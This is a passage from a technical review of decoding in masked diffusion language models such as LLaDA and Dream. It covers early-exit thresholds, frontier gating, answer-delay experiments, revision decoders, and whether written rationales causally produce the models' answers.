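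Early exit also works with decoders that keep several tokens per step. One such decoder, which keeps every prediction with confidence above 0.9, by itself made LLaDA 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K. Adding early exit raised this to 4.0 times, while accuracy went from 79.0% to 78.9%. For Dream, adding early exit raised the speed-up from 2.2 to 2.5 times but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

### Fine-tuning changes what the threshold means

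The base version of LLaDA-8B hardly benefited from early exit. With an answer slot, it scored 51.2% on GSM8K, and even a threshold of 1.0 made it only 1.01 times as fast. Horvitz and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies on the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. One copy was trained on human-written solutions, and the other on rationales that the base model had generated with the correct answers already filled in.

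| Training solutions | Full run | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 64.6% | 58.9% (1.4×) | 54.1% (1.7×) |
| Generated by the model | 66.1% | 66.2% (1.2×) | 64.7% (1.5×) |

The entropy of the answer fell earlier in both fine-tuned copies than in the base model. But at the same thresholds, the copy trained on human-written solutions lost 5.7 and 10.5 points, while the other lost at most 1.4. The same entropy was therefore a much less reliable sign of a finished answer in the first copy. Anyone who fine-tunes a model would need to retest the threshold, even for the same task.

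### Entropy exits against Prophet

Horvitz and colleagues also ran Prophet with its published settings. Both methods decoded 256 positions in blocks of 32:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Average steps | Steps divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Full run | 78.8% | 256.0 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Prophet | 74.3% | 164.5 | 1.56 |
| GSM8K | Entropy, threshold 0.05 | 78.5% | 225.6 | 1.13 |
| GSM8K | Entropy, threshold 0.1 | 78.0% | 198.5 | 1.29 |
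| GSM8K | Entropy, threshold 0.2 | 74.8% | 164.8 | 1.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | Full run | 72.3% | 256.0 | 1.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | Prophet | 72.2% | 251.9 | 1.02 |
| CommonsenseQA | Entropy, threshold 1.0 | 74.7% | 171.3 | 1.49 |
| CommonsenseQA | Entropy, threshold 1.2 | 76.2% | 137.6 | 1.86 |
| CommonsenseQA | Entropy, threshold 1.4 | 75.7% | 102.7 | 2.49 |

On GSM8K, the two methods scored within half a point of each other when they used the same number of steps, a difference well within chance for a test of 1,319 questions. Stopping at around step 165 lowered the score by four or more points with either rule, so the choice between logit gaps and entropy seems to matter less here than how early the decoder stops. This test also failed to reproduce Li and colleagues' result for Prophet, although the loss was smaller than other groups had found.

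On CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the entropy rule was clearly faster and more accurate than Prophet. But Prophet hardly ever stopped early, which suggests its thresholds were too strict for this setup. Horvitz and colleagues tried several entropy thresholds on each test but only one configuration of Prophet. Trying several thresholds for both methods would show whether entropy is the better signal.

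The best-performing thresholds also let the decoder stop while the model is still far from certain. If the model gives the five letters probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 1.16 nats. With a threshold of 1.2 and no uncertainty at the other answer positions, the decoder would stop and answer with an option the model gives only a 60% chance. Stopping early still gave accuracy almost four points higher than the full run, so the later steps apparently reduced accuracy on this test.

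### What is left of the rationale

Prophet fills every remaining mask when it stops, so a reader can't tell which parts of the solution came before the answer. ICE fills in only the answer, and its thinking section keeps the template and whatever the model had written so far, which on MMLU is almost nothing. Reasoning-as-infilling also leaves the unwritten reasoning masked.

Horvitz and colleagues show the effect on a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. Without early exit, LLaDA wrote a full solution in five steps. With early exit at a threshold of 0.5, it wrote an introduction and the start of the first step, followed by masks and the answer 18. At a threshold of 0.7, it still answered 18, but the only visible reasoning was "To determine".

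None of the subtraction or multiplication was on the canvas at that point. The model keeps only the visible text between passes, and those two words contain no intermediate result, so it must have worked out the answer from the question without written steps. When forced to answer with no reasoning tokens, the model gave 14. It's hard to see how two introductory words would help with the arithmetic, and a single example can't show whether such changes are common.

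After the early exit, an operator who wants a readable explanation could let the decoder fill in the remaining masks. The model would then generate that text conditioned on the answer.

### Longer reasoning and longer answers

Placing the slot at a fixed position also fixes the number of positions available for reasoning. Horvitz and colleagues tried to avoid this limit with DreamOn-7B, a diffusion model that can change the length of its output during generation. The model was fine-tuned on programming problems, and without a slot it scored only 4.9% on GSM8K. With a slot, it scored 66.4% when it could delete unneeded positions and 60.6% when it could not. Adding early exit to the version with deletions cut the average time per problem from 10.3 to 6.5 seconds, with an accuracy of 66.0%.

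Lee, Kim and Kwak's decoder instead inserts more masks between two fixed phrases when the model's confidence in any token between them falls below a threshold. This raised the GSM8K accuracy of the base version of Dream from 36.0% to 44.6%.

Longer answers are harder for both early-exit methods. Jin and colleagues tested ICE only on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and Horvitz and colleagues also limited their tests to short answers. The entropy total grows with answer length. A 200-token program with an average entropy of 0.01 nats per token has a total of 2 nats, 20 times the threshold that worked for LLaDA on GSM8K. ICE avoids this growth by averaging, but one very uncertain token among 200 would then barely change the score, even if it broke the program.

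It's also unclear where the answer slot would go. Horvitz and colleagues suggest using a function definition as the fixed text for programming tasks. But Yeom and colleagues point out that a function's body and return value together make up the answer, so there is no separate explanation to skip.

Fixed text can still improve longer outputs when the decoder doesn't stop early. In Lee, Kim and Kwak's tests, it raised instruction-tuned LLaDA's score on HumanEval from 15.9% to 32.9%. On a trip-planning test scored by the share of constraints a plan satisfies, it raised instruction-tuned Dream's score from 0.6% to 16.3% but left LLaDA's at about 12%.

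## Does making the answer wait improve it?

Delaying the answer raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy in one experiment and lowered it in another. On arithmetic questions, Yeom and colleagues kept the model from committing its answer until halfway through the run, and accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0%. On fact checking, Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, held back the verdict until the model had written most of its response, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. The most likely reason is that writing out the steps adds information when the model has to calculate the answer, but adds mostly errors when the prompt already contains the evidence. This explanation is still untested, because the experiments also differ in other ways.

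### Frontier gating

Yeom and colleagues' simpler way of delaying the answer is a rule they call frontier gating. The frontier $f$ is the leftmost position that is still masked, and the decoder may commit only positions $f$ to $f + 15$. The model still predicts the whole canvas, but the decoder keeps only the most confident predictions inside this window. An answer at position 200 therefore cannot be committed until positions 1 to 184 are full. Unlike a fixed block, the window moves right as soon as the frontier position is filled.

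On 1,069 GSM8K questions with a canvas of 512, gating raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy with both of the prompts that allow reasoning:

| Prompt | Free order | Frontier gating | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish with "The answer is X" | 76.9% | 82.5% | 5.6 |
| The same, after "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% | 8.9 |

The step-by-step sentence lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in free order but made no clear difference under gating. This fits the earlier finding that the sentence makes more free-order runs answer-first. Gating raised accuracy by 3.3 points more with the sentence than without it (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1).

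Gating also helped most in answer-first runs, as we would expect if early answers cause errors. With the shorter prompt, it corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers in those runs and 16.4% of the wrong answers in the other runs. But Yeom and colleagues did not choose which runs would be answer-first, so the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, many of the errors in the other runs may come from problems that the model can't solve in any order. Gating also changes when every token commits, not only the answer.

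A third prompt asked for the answer alone. Gating left every response to this prompt unchanged on 250 questions, because a seven-token response fits inside the window.

### The gain shrinks on a longer canvas

On MATH-500, the benefit of gating depended on the canvas length. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with free order:

| Model | 256 positions | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
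|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | +9.3 | +8.1 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | +13.0 | +6.9 | not tested | +4.9 |
| Dream-7B | +3.2 | +2.4 | not tested | +5.3 |

For the two LLaDA models, the gain fell along with backfill. According to Yeom and colleagues, this is because a model that commits to its answer early on a short canvas uses most of the remaining positions for text that can no longer affect the answer. With gating, LLaDA-8B scored 35.6% on 512 positions, about the same as its 34.8% in free order on 1,024.

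Dream doesn't fit this explanation, since it had almost no backfill at any length and gained most on the longest canvas. Part of that gain comes from 54 free-order responses that filled all 1,024 positions and were all wrong. Without them, the gain is 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

Waiting longer did not steadily improve accuracy either. Yeom and colleagues tried windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 positions with LLaDA-8B. Window width affected when the model committed to its answer, but the accuracies were too close to rank, and all were higher than with free order. On two programming tests, gating made no measurable difference.

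### Gating compared with ordinary blocks

Free order on an open canvas is a weak baseline for LLaDA. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, compared gating with ordinary block decoding as well. Their decoders commit every eligible prediction with a confidence of at least 0.9. If there are none, a fallback rule commits a single token, normally the most confident one. These are LLaDA-8B's GSM8K scores with two different prompts:

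| Decoder | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| One block of 256, free order | 50.6% | 35.5% |
| The same, with end markers allowed only at the frontier | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| The same, with frontier gating | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| The same, committing only an unbroken run from the frontier | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Blocks of 32, free order inside each | 73.2% | 80.3% |

Gating recovers the accuracy that the open canvas loses, but it does only about as well as blocks of 32, so someone who already decodes in short blocks has little to gain from it. Yeom and colleagues found a similar result in a smaller comparison on 247 questions, where gating scored 84.6% and blocks of 32 scored 84.2% with the shorter prompt.

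The second row of the table separates two causes of the loss. Early end markers account for 3.4 points with prompt A and 21.9 with prompt B. The rest comes from other tokens that the model commits before the text to their left. In Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-3B, a model trained on blocks of 32, early end markers account for nearly all of the loss. Yeom and colleagues suppressed end markers in their main runs, so their gains probably come mostly from the order in which the model commits the other tokens.

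Makarov and colleagues also traced failures to single steps. They took problems that a model solved from left to right but failed in free order, and found the first token where the two runs differed. In LLaDA, 68% of these failures began with a fallback commit, although only 17% of all commits were fallbacks. At those steps the decoder had to commit a token, and it often chose one far from the frontier.

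They then reran failed responses from two other models, restricting only that step to the frontier. This repaired 7 to 39 percentage points more of the failures than restricting a similar earlier step. This is good evidence that one premature token can ruin a response, but the token doesn't have to be part of the answer.

Short blocks can also make the decoder commit a token too soon, because it must commit the token at a block's right-hand edge before generating any text after it. *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the blocks with a sliding window. The window starts at the leftmost mask and holds up to 16 masked positions, but it can stretch to 128 positions in total if many are already filled. Inside the window, the decoder commits confident predictions and leaves uncertain positions masked while it fills in their neighbours.

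Compared with fixed blocks, this raised scores by 1.73% on average and by 16.5% in the best case, in about the same time. The rule defers uncertain tokens, whether or not they belong to the answer, so it doesn't delay a wrong answer that the model is confident in once that answer is inside the window.

### Delaying only the answer

Yeom and colleagues ran a second experiment, delaying one position at a time, to test whether the timing of the answer itself matters. They turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The three wrong options are answers to other problems and have the same order of magnitude as the correct answer. The canvas contains the fixed text "Reasoning:", 280 masked positions, the fixed text "Final answer:" and one masked position for the letter.

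The model answers every question three times:

1. In the free run, nothing is held back, and the experimenters record when each token commits. The letter typically commits after 2% of the steps in LLaDA-8B and 0.7% in Dream, which is about step 6 and step 2 of 281.
2. In the answer-delay run, the decoder sets the confidence of the answer position to minus infinity until step 140. The model still predicts the letter at every step, but the letter can't commit until about half of the reasoning positions are full.
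3. In the matched run, the decoder does the same to one reasoning token. The experimenters pick a token that committed at nearly the same moment as the answer in the free run, typically within one step.

The matched run shows whether delaying any early token would have the same effect.

| Model | Free | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer delay minus matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
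| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

All three differences are larger than chance would easily explain, though only just for LLaDA-1.5. The matched delay displaced more of the decoder's other choices in every model, so it was not a milder disturbance.

Dream's gain looks much larger mainly because Dream had more wrong answers to fix. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the free run, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the delay corrects, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

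$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,s.$$

Yeom and colleagues' counts give $r$ = 34% for LLaDA-8B, 38% for LLaDA-1.5 and 40% for Dream, so the delay corrected a similar share of wrong answers in all three. The values of $s$ are 1.4%, 1.9% and 6.5%. The formula also shows why delaying an already accurate answer is risky, since at $p$ = 86.7%, $r$ has to be 6.5 times $s$ to break even.

Yeom and colleagues limit their causal claim to outputs with a reserved answer slot. The slot makes the answer commit far earlier than usual. In ordinary MATH-500 responses, the answer committed after 23% of the steps in LLaDA-8B and 42% in Dream, so a delay there would have less to correct. The letter may also matter because it is an unusually influential token. The matched token had the same timing but may not have had the same influence, so delaying a key intermediate result would be a stronger comparison. Yeom and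 colleagues also can't explain why Dream scores only 55.3% on this task when it does better than LLaDA-8B on MATH-500.

The multiple-choice format also makes the problems much easier. When Yeom and colleagues asked LLaDA-8B for only the answer to open-ended GSM8K questions, it got 45.7% right. If it could solve the same share here and guessed on the rest, it would score about 59%, far below the 86.7% it scored in the free run. The wrong options come from unrelated problems, so a rough estimate may often be enough to rule them out.

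### When waiting spoils a correct verdict

Devasier tested LLaDA-8B on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence gathered from the web. Each prompt contained a claim and its evidence, with the evidence written as questions and answers. The model had to return a verdict, "True" or "False", and a short justification in JSON. The canvas had 64 positions, about 48 of them for the justification, and the decoder filled one per step.

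The verdict settled within the first few steps whether the prompt placed it before or after the justification. Accuracy was 86.2% with the verdict first and 89.0% with the justification first.

Devasier then kept the verdict masked until the model had written a set share of the other tokens:

| Share written before the verdict could commit | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 86.6% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 71.9% |

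The percentages are of a 64-token span, so 25% is 16 tokens. The model usually wrote the brackets and field names within its first 10 to 16 tokens, so with a 25% delay it wrote almost no justification before the verdict. Accuracy began to fall only when the model had to write actual sentences of justification first. The score at 0% delay equals the score for the verdict-first layout, so the delayed runs probably used that layout too.

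Devasier calls the cause "refinement drift". At first, the model's top prediction for the verdict is often correct. The model then writes a justification that contains a mistake, such as a misread date. It predicts the masked verdict again at every step, conditioned on the text containing that mistake, and as mistakes build up, its top prediction can change to the wrong verdict. When the delay ends, the decoder commits the model's current prediction.

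The verdict can drift only until the decoder commits it, which in an ordinary run happens within a few steps. After that, errors in the justification can no longer change the verdict, but a verdict that was wrong from the start can't be corrected either.

*Time Is a Feature* found a similar reversal in mathematics, called "temporal oscillation", but without a forced delay. On GSM8K, early predictions had lower entropy on questions the model got right and later got wrong than on questions it never got right. The model apparently had fairly high confidence in some correct answers that it later replaced.

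The fall of 14.3 points is too large to be sampling error on 500 claims, but drift may not explain all of it. Devasier describes reversals as frequent without giving a count. The delay also changes the justification, because the model normally writes it with the verdict already in its context. Without a correct verdict to guide it, the model could write a worse justification. Separate tests with deliberately bad justifications show that the verdict depends on the justification's content.

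### Why the two results differ

The two experiments used the same version of LLaDA-8B and started from nearly the same accuracy, so neither the model nor the room for improvement explains the difference.

| | Yeom and colleagues | Devasier |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Arithmetic problems with four options | True or false verdicts on claims |
| In the prompt | The numbers, but not the intermediate results | Evidence that bears directly on the verdict |
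| Space for reasoning | 280 positions | About 48 positions |
| Delay | Until step 140 of 281 | Until 16, 32, 48 or 58 of 64 tokens |
| Accuracy without a delay | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy with a delay of about half the run | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Equal delay of another token | Yes | No |

The difference in task is the most plausible explanation. An arithmetic problem gives the starting numbers, and writing down an intermediate result saves the model from recomputing it within a single pass. In the fact-checking task, people had already found the relevant evidence, so the justification could only restate it, and each restatement could introduce an error. Devasier leaves open whether drift would occur in advanced mathematics, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

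The length of the reasoning could also matter. Halfway through Devasier's runs, the justification was only a sentence fragment, which may mislead more than it informs. But accuracy kept falling at 75% and 90%, when the justification was nearly complete, so incompleteness can't fully explain the drop.

The length of the delay is a weaker explanation. Yeom and colleagues used a delay that was longer in steps, and it still helped. They tried only one release point, so accuracy might have dropped if they had held the letter until 90% of the run. Frontier gating is some evidence against this, because it delayed LLaDA-8B's median answer on a 512-position canvas to 96% of the run and accuracy on MATH-500 still rose.

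A direct test would vary only the prompt. If the arithmetic prompts supplied the intermediate results, waiting should stop helping. If the fact-checking prompts left out some of the evidence, so the model had to infer it, waiting should do less harm.

### The flexibility trap

Restricting the order can also affect how many different solutions a model finds. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, compared left-to-right decoding with low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32. They measured accuracy on one attempt and also pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 sampled attempts is correct. For LLaDA-8B, they found:

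| Test | One attempt, by confidence | One attempt, left to right | 128 attempts, by confidence | 128 attempts, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| MATH-500 | 30.4% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| HumanEval | 40.5% | 34.5% | 67.1% | 83.0% |

The freer order matched or beat left-to-right order on a single attempt and did worse only over many attempts. These results don't conflict with the gains from gating, because blocks of 32 already keep the answer near the end.

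Ni and colleagues trace the loss of variety to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where a solution could continue in several ways. The model has low confidence at these points, so a decoder that chooses positions by confidence skips them and fills in easier text further on. By the time it returns to them, the later text leaves only one word that fits. They call this "entropy degradation". Fixing the answer early could narrow the reasoning that precedes it in the text in the same way.

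More varied attempts are useful in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct samples. Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B on samples written from left to right, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.6% to 89.1%, even though the final test again used low-confidence remasking in blocks. When training used a fixed random order, accuracy reached only 82.2%.

Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, argue that the order is not to blame. When a decoder samples at random instead of always taking the top prediction, low-confidence remasking draws a token for every masked position and keeps only the draw with the highest probability. An unlikely token survives only if every other draw was at least as unlikely. Suppose $m$ masked positions all have the same probabilities, and the top token has probability $c$. The chance of keeping any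 other token is

$$(1-c)^m$$

instead of $1-c$. With $c = 0.1$ and $m = 128$, it falls from 90% to about 0.00014%.

LLaDA-8B shows the same effect. At a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only 0.7% of the tokens that low-confidence remasking kept on GSM8K differed from the model's top prediction. Jeon and colleagues then changed the rule so that the decoder picks the most confident position before drawing a token for it. The share rose to 37.6%, and success over many attempts became comparable to that of left-to-right decoding. The new rule still delays uncertain positions, so the filter on sampled tokens explains most of the gap, not the delay of words like "Therefore".

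Committing the first token at the most *uncertain* position, then choosing the remaining positions by confidence, did better than left-to-right order. It also improved reinforcement learning results by 0.6 to 3.6 points across three training methods and four tests.

*Fork-dLLM* (2026) keeps most of the decoder's freedom to choose the order and changes only the fallback. When no prediction is confident enough, the decoder commits the leftmost masked position instead of the most confident one. This matched left-to-right decoding over many attempts with two to three times fewer model passes. Models that already write almost in order may have little room to improve on a single attempt. In *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026), strict left-to-right order beat the best free-order rule by 1.9 points on HumanEval in SDAR, a model that generates in blocks.

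### Letting a committed answer change

A decoder could instead commit to an answer early and correct it later. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces D3IM, a decoder that works this way. At each step, the model predicts every position again, including the filled ones. The decoder keeps the most confident predictions and masks everything else, so a token stays only if the model keeps predicting it with enough confidence.

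With an unmodified LLaDA-8B, this lowered GSM8K accuracy at 64 steps from 55.3% to 48.0%. Many of the changes only swapped words for line breaks and back. When the model had filled a position with a wrong token, it predicted the same wrong token again 70.1% of the time and the right one 9.2%.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, trace this weakness to training, which scores the model only on masked positions and never on whether a visible token is right. They put one wrong token into working programs and found that three models gave it the lowest confidence in 9% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. Repeated remasking can therefore erase correct tokens and leave the mistake in place. With Dream-7B, 77.6% of the programs worked after one round of repair but only 73.2% after four.

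Training a model to correct its own visible mistakes helps. Yu, Zhang and colleagues had LLaDA-8B fill in part of a masked text, left its most confident guesses visible, and trained it to restore the original tokens in those positions as well as in the masked ones. After about 20 minutes of training on one GPU, the model repeated its own wrong tokens only 17.0% of the time, and it scored 68.3% on GSM8K with D3IM. The trained model scored 52.8% without revision, so the gain depends on combining the training with revision.

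It is less clear that revision corrects answers the decoder commits to too early. On 200 GSM8K questions, the trained model with D3IM scored 66.0% when the prompt asked for the reasoning first and 68.0% when it asked for the answer first. Yu and colleagues see this as consistent with revision limiting the harm from early answers. But the unmodified model with ordinary decoding also scored about the same in both orders, at 55.5% and 56.0%, so asking for the answer first caused no loss of accuracy for revision to recover. A better test would count how often the decoder replaces a wrong answer with a right one at the answer position, and how often it does the reverse.

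## Did the written reasoning cause the answer?

If committed tokens never change, any part of the rationale that the decoder commits after the answer can't have helped produce it. Even when most of the rationale commits after the answer, this doesn't establish that the model made it up to justify the answer. The few tokens committed earlier may include the decisive step, and the network can also work on the problem at positions where the decoder hasn't written anything yet. Experiments that alter the rationale show that these models can use one, but not how often they do so in ordinary decoding.

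### What the order of commitment rules out

If a decoder never changes a filled position and commits the answer at step 40, the other words it commits at that step or later could not have affected the answer. They were all still masks when the network predicted it, even those committed at step 40, because the network makes all of a step's predictions before the decoder keeps any of them.

Liao and Li (2026) found no exceptions to this rule in *The Answer Is Not the State*. They gave Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B 50 problems with eight arithmetic steps each. At one of six points in each run, they wrote one of three messages into the canvas: a correct hint, a misleading hint, or a statement that no hint was available. In 395 of the 600 combinations of model, problem and timing, the answer was already committed when the message was added. In each of those 395 cases, the answer was the same whichever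 message the model got.

Suppose a rationale has 100 tokens and 23 of them commit before the answer. Any of those 23 could have helped cause the answer, but the other 77 can't have. These proportions match LLaDA-8B's result on MATH-500, where backfill was 77% with a canvas of 512 positions.

The percentage doesn't show what the 23 tokens contain. They might be an opening such as "To find the total, we need to add", or they might include the key calculation. In the invented run about Ana's pens, the only rationale tokens that committed before the answer were a comma and the word "pens", so the model can't have taken the sum from the canvas. If "8 + 5 = 13" had committed before the answer and a long introduction after it, the backfill could have been just as high, even though the calculation could have determined the answer.

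When an answer has more than one token, backfill can slightly overstate how much text committed too late to influence any part of it, because Yeom and colleagues time the answer by its median token. If the three tokens of an answer commit at steps 30, 40 and 90, a rationale token that commits at step 60 counts as backfill, although it could have influenced the last answer token.

The argument also doesn't apply to first appearance. If the correct answer first appears at step 20 but isn't committed until step 200, any text added in between could have changed the prediction or stopped it from changing. Li and colleagues' figure of 97% by the halfway point therefore doesn't show that the second half of the rationale had no effect.

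A masked answer isn't always easy to change, though. When the answer was still open in Liao and Li's arithmetic runs, the correct hint raised Dream's accuracy by 33.7 points compared with no hint but lowered LLaDA's by 11.9 points. LLaDA had only 42 such cases, so its figure is uncertain.

### Computation at positions that are still blank

Even if the 23 early tokens are all filler, the answer isn't necessarily a guess. In a single pass, the network computes activations at every position, including the masked ones, and each position can use the activations at the others. The activations at a masked position that will later hold an intermediate result may already represent a likely value for it, and the answer position can use that value before the decoder writes it.

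He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, call these positions "latent tokens", meaning positions that the network predicts in a pass but the decoder doesn't fill. To test whether latent tokens matter, they trained two versions of small models on logic puzzles. Each blank could use information from every other blank in the standard version, but only from itself and the filled positions in the restricted version. Both versions first filled the positions they predicted with the most confidence.

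| Puzzle | Blanks can use other blanks | Blanks can't use other blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Zebra (matching people to attributes from clues) | 96.9% | 71.5% |

The restricted models still had access to all the filled cells, so the loss suggests that useful computation happens at the blank positions. But the two versions were trained separately, and the restriction may simply have made training less effective.

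A second experiment avoids this problem by varying the number of usable blanks without retraining the model. In this model, a blank can draw on other blanks only if they come earlier in the input, so He and colleagues increased the number by moving more blanks ahead of the position being filled. Accuracy on the puzzles rose with the number of usable blanks in most settings. On ordinary text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, fell from about 48 to 40. One model trained directly on Sudoku puzzles showed no strong trend.

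Extra blank space doesn't help by itself. He et al. also trained left-to-right models on 36-by-36 Sudoku boards, varying the number of blanks after the position being filled. More blanks improved the boards when training taught the model to predict the contents of each blank, but made them worse when training scored only the next token.

These results show that a masked diffusion model can use its blank positions for more than storage, so an early answer doesn't prove that the model guessed. But the results come from small models, mostly on puzzles with a rigid structure, and they don't show that LLaDA works out a word problem at those positions.

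### What carries over from one step to the next

In standard models, computation at blank positions lasts for only one pass. *MetaState* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the decoder turns the network's activations into a few tokens and discards the rest, so the next step starts again from the visible text. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a related loss, the "sampling wall". The network may assign a high probability to 13 and a slightly lower one to 15, but once the decoder picks 13, the next step has no record of 15.

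Yeom and colleagues rightly warn against treating an answer that commits early as a guess from general frequencies, since every step has the full question as input. They add that several full passes may have contributed to the answer, but earlier passes can contribute only through the tokens they left on the canvas. If those tokens are all filler, the model has in effect worked out the answer in a single pass, even if the answer commits at step 20.

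Svete and Sabharwal make the same point in their theory, where the written text carries information from one step to the next. Because the text can hold only so much, a model may need extra output positions to store intermediate results. Their proofs also show that a masked diffusion model limited to a fixed number of passes, however long the problem, is no more powerful than an ordinary transformer making a single pass. So if an answer commits with no useful text in view, a single pass must be able to produce it. The model could have done real arithmetic, recalled a similar problem or guessed, and we can't tell which from the order of writing.

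Xia and colleagues tested whether the lost information matters by adding a small memory that persists between steps. They trained only the memory, which added about 0.6% more parameters, and left LLaDA and Dream unchanged. Scores on two mathematics tests and two programming tests rose by an average of 4.5 points. Some of that gain could come from the additional training, which the models without the memory didn't receive. A model with such a memory could also carry a calculation from step to step without writing it down, so its visible text would show even less of how it reached the answer.

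### Unneeded text and unneeded reasoning

A successful early exit shows that the text not yet written was unnecessary for that answer. But the decoder may already have written the important steps, so the exit doesn't show that the model needed no reasoning. At Prophet's average exit on GSM8K, for example, well over half of the canvas was already filled.

Asking for the answer alone is a more direct test of whether the model needs reasoning. On 247 GSM8K questions with free-order decoding, LLaDA-8B's accuracy was 45.7% when it answered directly and 77.7% when Yeom and colleagues' prompt allowed reasoning.

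The difference gives a minimum for how often the permission to reason mattered. Let $d$ be the accuracy of direct answers and $r$ the accuracy with reasoning allowed. Even if the model also solved every directly answered question when it could reason, the share of questions it got right only with reasoning is at least

$$r - d = 0.777 - 0.457 = 0.320.$$

That is at least 41% ($0.320/0.777$) of the questions it got right with reasoning allowed. The true share is higher if reasoning also caused it to miss some questions it would have got right without reasoning.

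Still, 45.7% is far too high for random guessing, because these answers are open-ended numbers. The model can evidently solve many GSM8K questions without writing out any steps. Some early answers in ordinary responses could come from the same ability.

The 32-point gap doesn't show that the written tokens made the difference. Under the answer-only prompt, the model also has no working to predict at the blank positions, which may remove useful computation along with the text. The gap is also an average over all responses. In Yeom and colleagues' larger sample, only 15.9% of responses to the prompt that allows reasoning were answer-first, so most of the benefit could come from responses in which the reasoning was committed first. It would help to know the direct-answer accuracy on just the questions that produce answer-first responses. High accuracy on those questions would suggest that the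 model commits early when it can answer correctly without the working.

### The possible routes to an answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a response as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the rationale. If the model instead answers directly from the prompt, the response is unfaithful, even if the rationale matches the answer perfectly. Under this definition, a rationale is *sufficient* if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer, and *necessary* if changing it changes the answer.

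For a masked diffusion model, the rationale has to be split at the moment when the answer commits. If $P$ is the prompt, $A$ the answer, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the rationale tokens that commit before and after it, the possible influences include

$$P \to R_1 \to A \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P \to A.$$

The order of commitment rules out an arrow from $R_2$ to $A$, but it doesn't show whether the answer came through $R_1$ or directly from the prompt. To find out, an experimenter has to change part of the text and see what happens to the rest.

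*Necessary* can also mean two things in such experiments. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of autoregressive models, distinguishes between whether a model needs its rationale and whether a wrong rationale constrains what it writes next. A model might solve a problem without a rationale and still follow a bad one that is already on the canvas.

### Forcing a wrong verdict

Devasier also used the fact-checking task to test whether the verdict influences the justification and whether the justification influences the verdict. In the first test, Devasier wrote the wrong verdict into the canvas and let the model fill in the justification. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then sorted the justifications by type of error.

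In 44% of cases, LLaDA's justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, the justification supported the wrong verdict through logical errors (37% of all cases), invented facts (13%) or other failures (6%).

The answer can therefore shape text that the model writes after it, but it doesn't fully control that text, which often followed the evidence in the prompt instead. The balance may differ in ordinary responses, because Devasier imposed verdicts that the model would usually have rejected. The model might defend a wrong verdict more readily if it had chosen it itself. The percentages depend on an automated judge. Devasier reviewed about 50 justifications by hand to define the categories but doesn't report how often the judge agreed with a person.

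In the second test, Devasier gave the corrupted justifications from the first test back to the model and let it fill in only the verdict. To stop it from copying a stated conclusion, Devasier masked words such as "true", "false" and "supported". Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 86.2% in an ordinary run that put the verdict first. With the dataset's human-written justifications instead, accuracy was 97.1%.

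One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence in the prompt supported the appointment but gave no date. With the verdict "false" already in place, LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and that the confirmation took place on September 26. When it got this text back with the verdict blank, it judged the claim false.

The drop to 57.3% probably overstates how closely the model follows its justifications, because accuracy was only 17.2% on true claims, compared with 73.4% on false ones. Together with the overall score, these rates imply that about 29% of the claims were true, so answering "False" every time would have scored about 71%. When a justification argued against a claim, the model agreed with it 85.6% of the time, but when it argued for a claim, the model agreed only 26.6% of the time.

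Devasier suggests that masking the label words removes most of the signal from supportive text, while hostile text still contains words such as "hoax" and "fake news". With little signal left, the model may default to treating a claim under fact-checking as false. The paper also leaves unclear whether the second test included the 44% of justifications that had supported the correct verdict. If it did, part of the input wasn't misleading.

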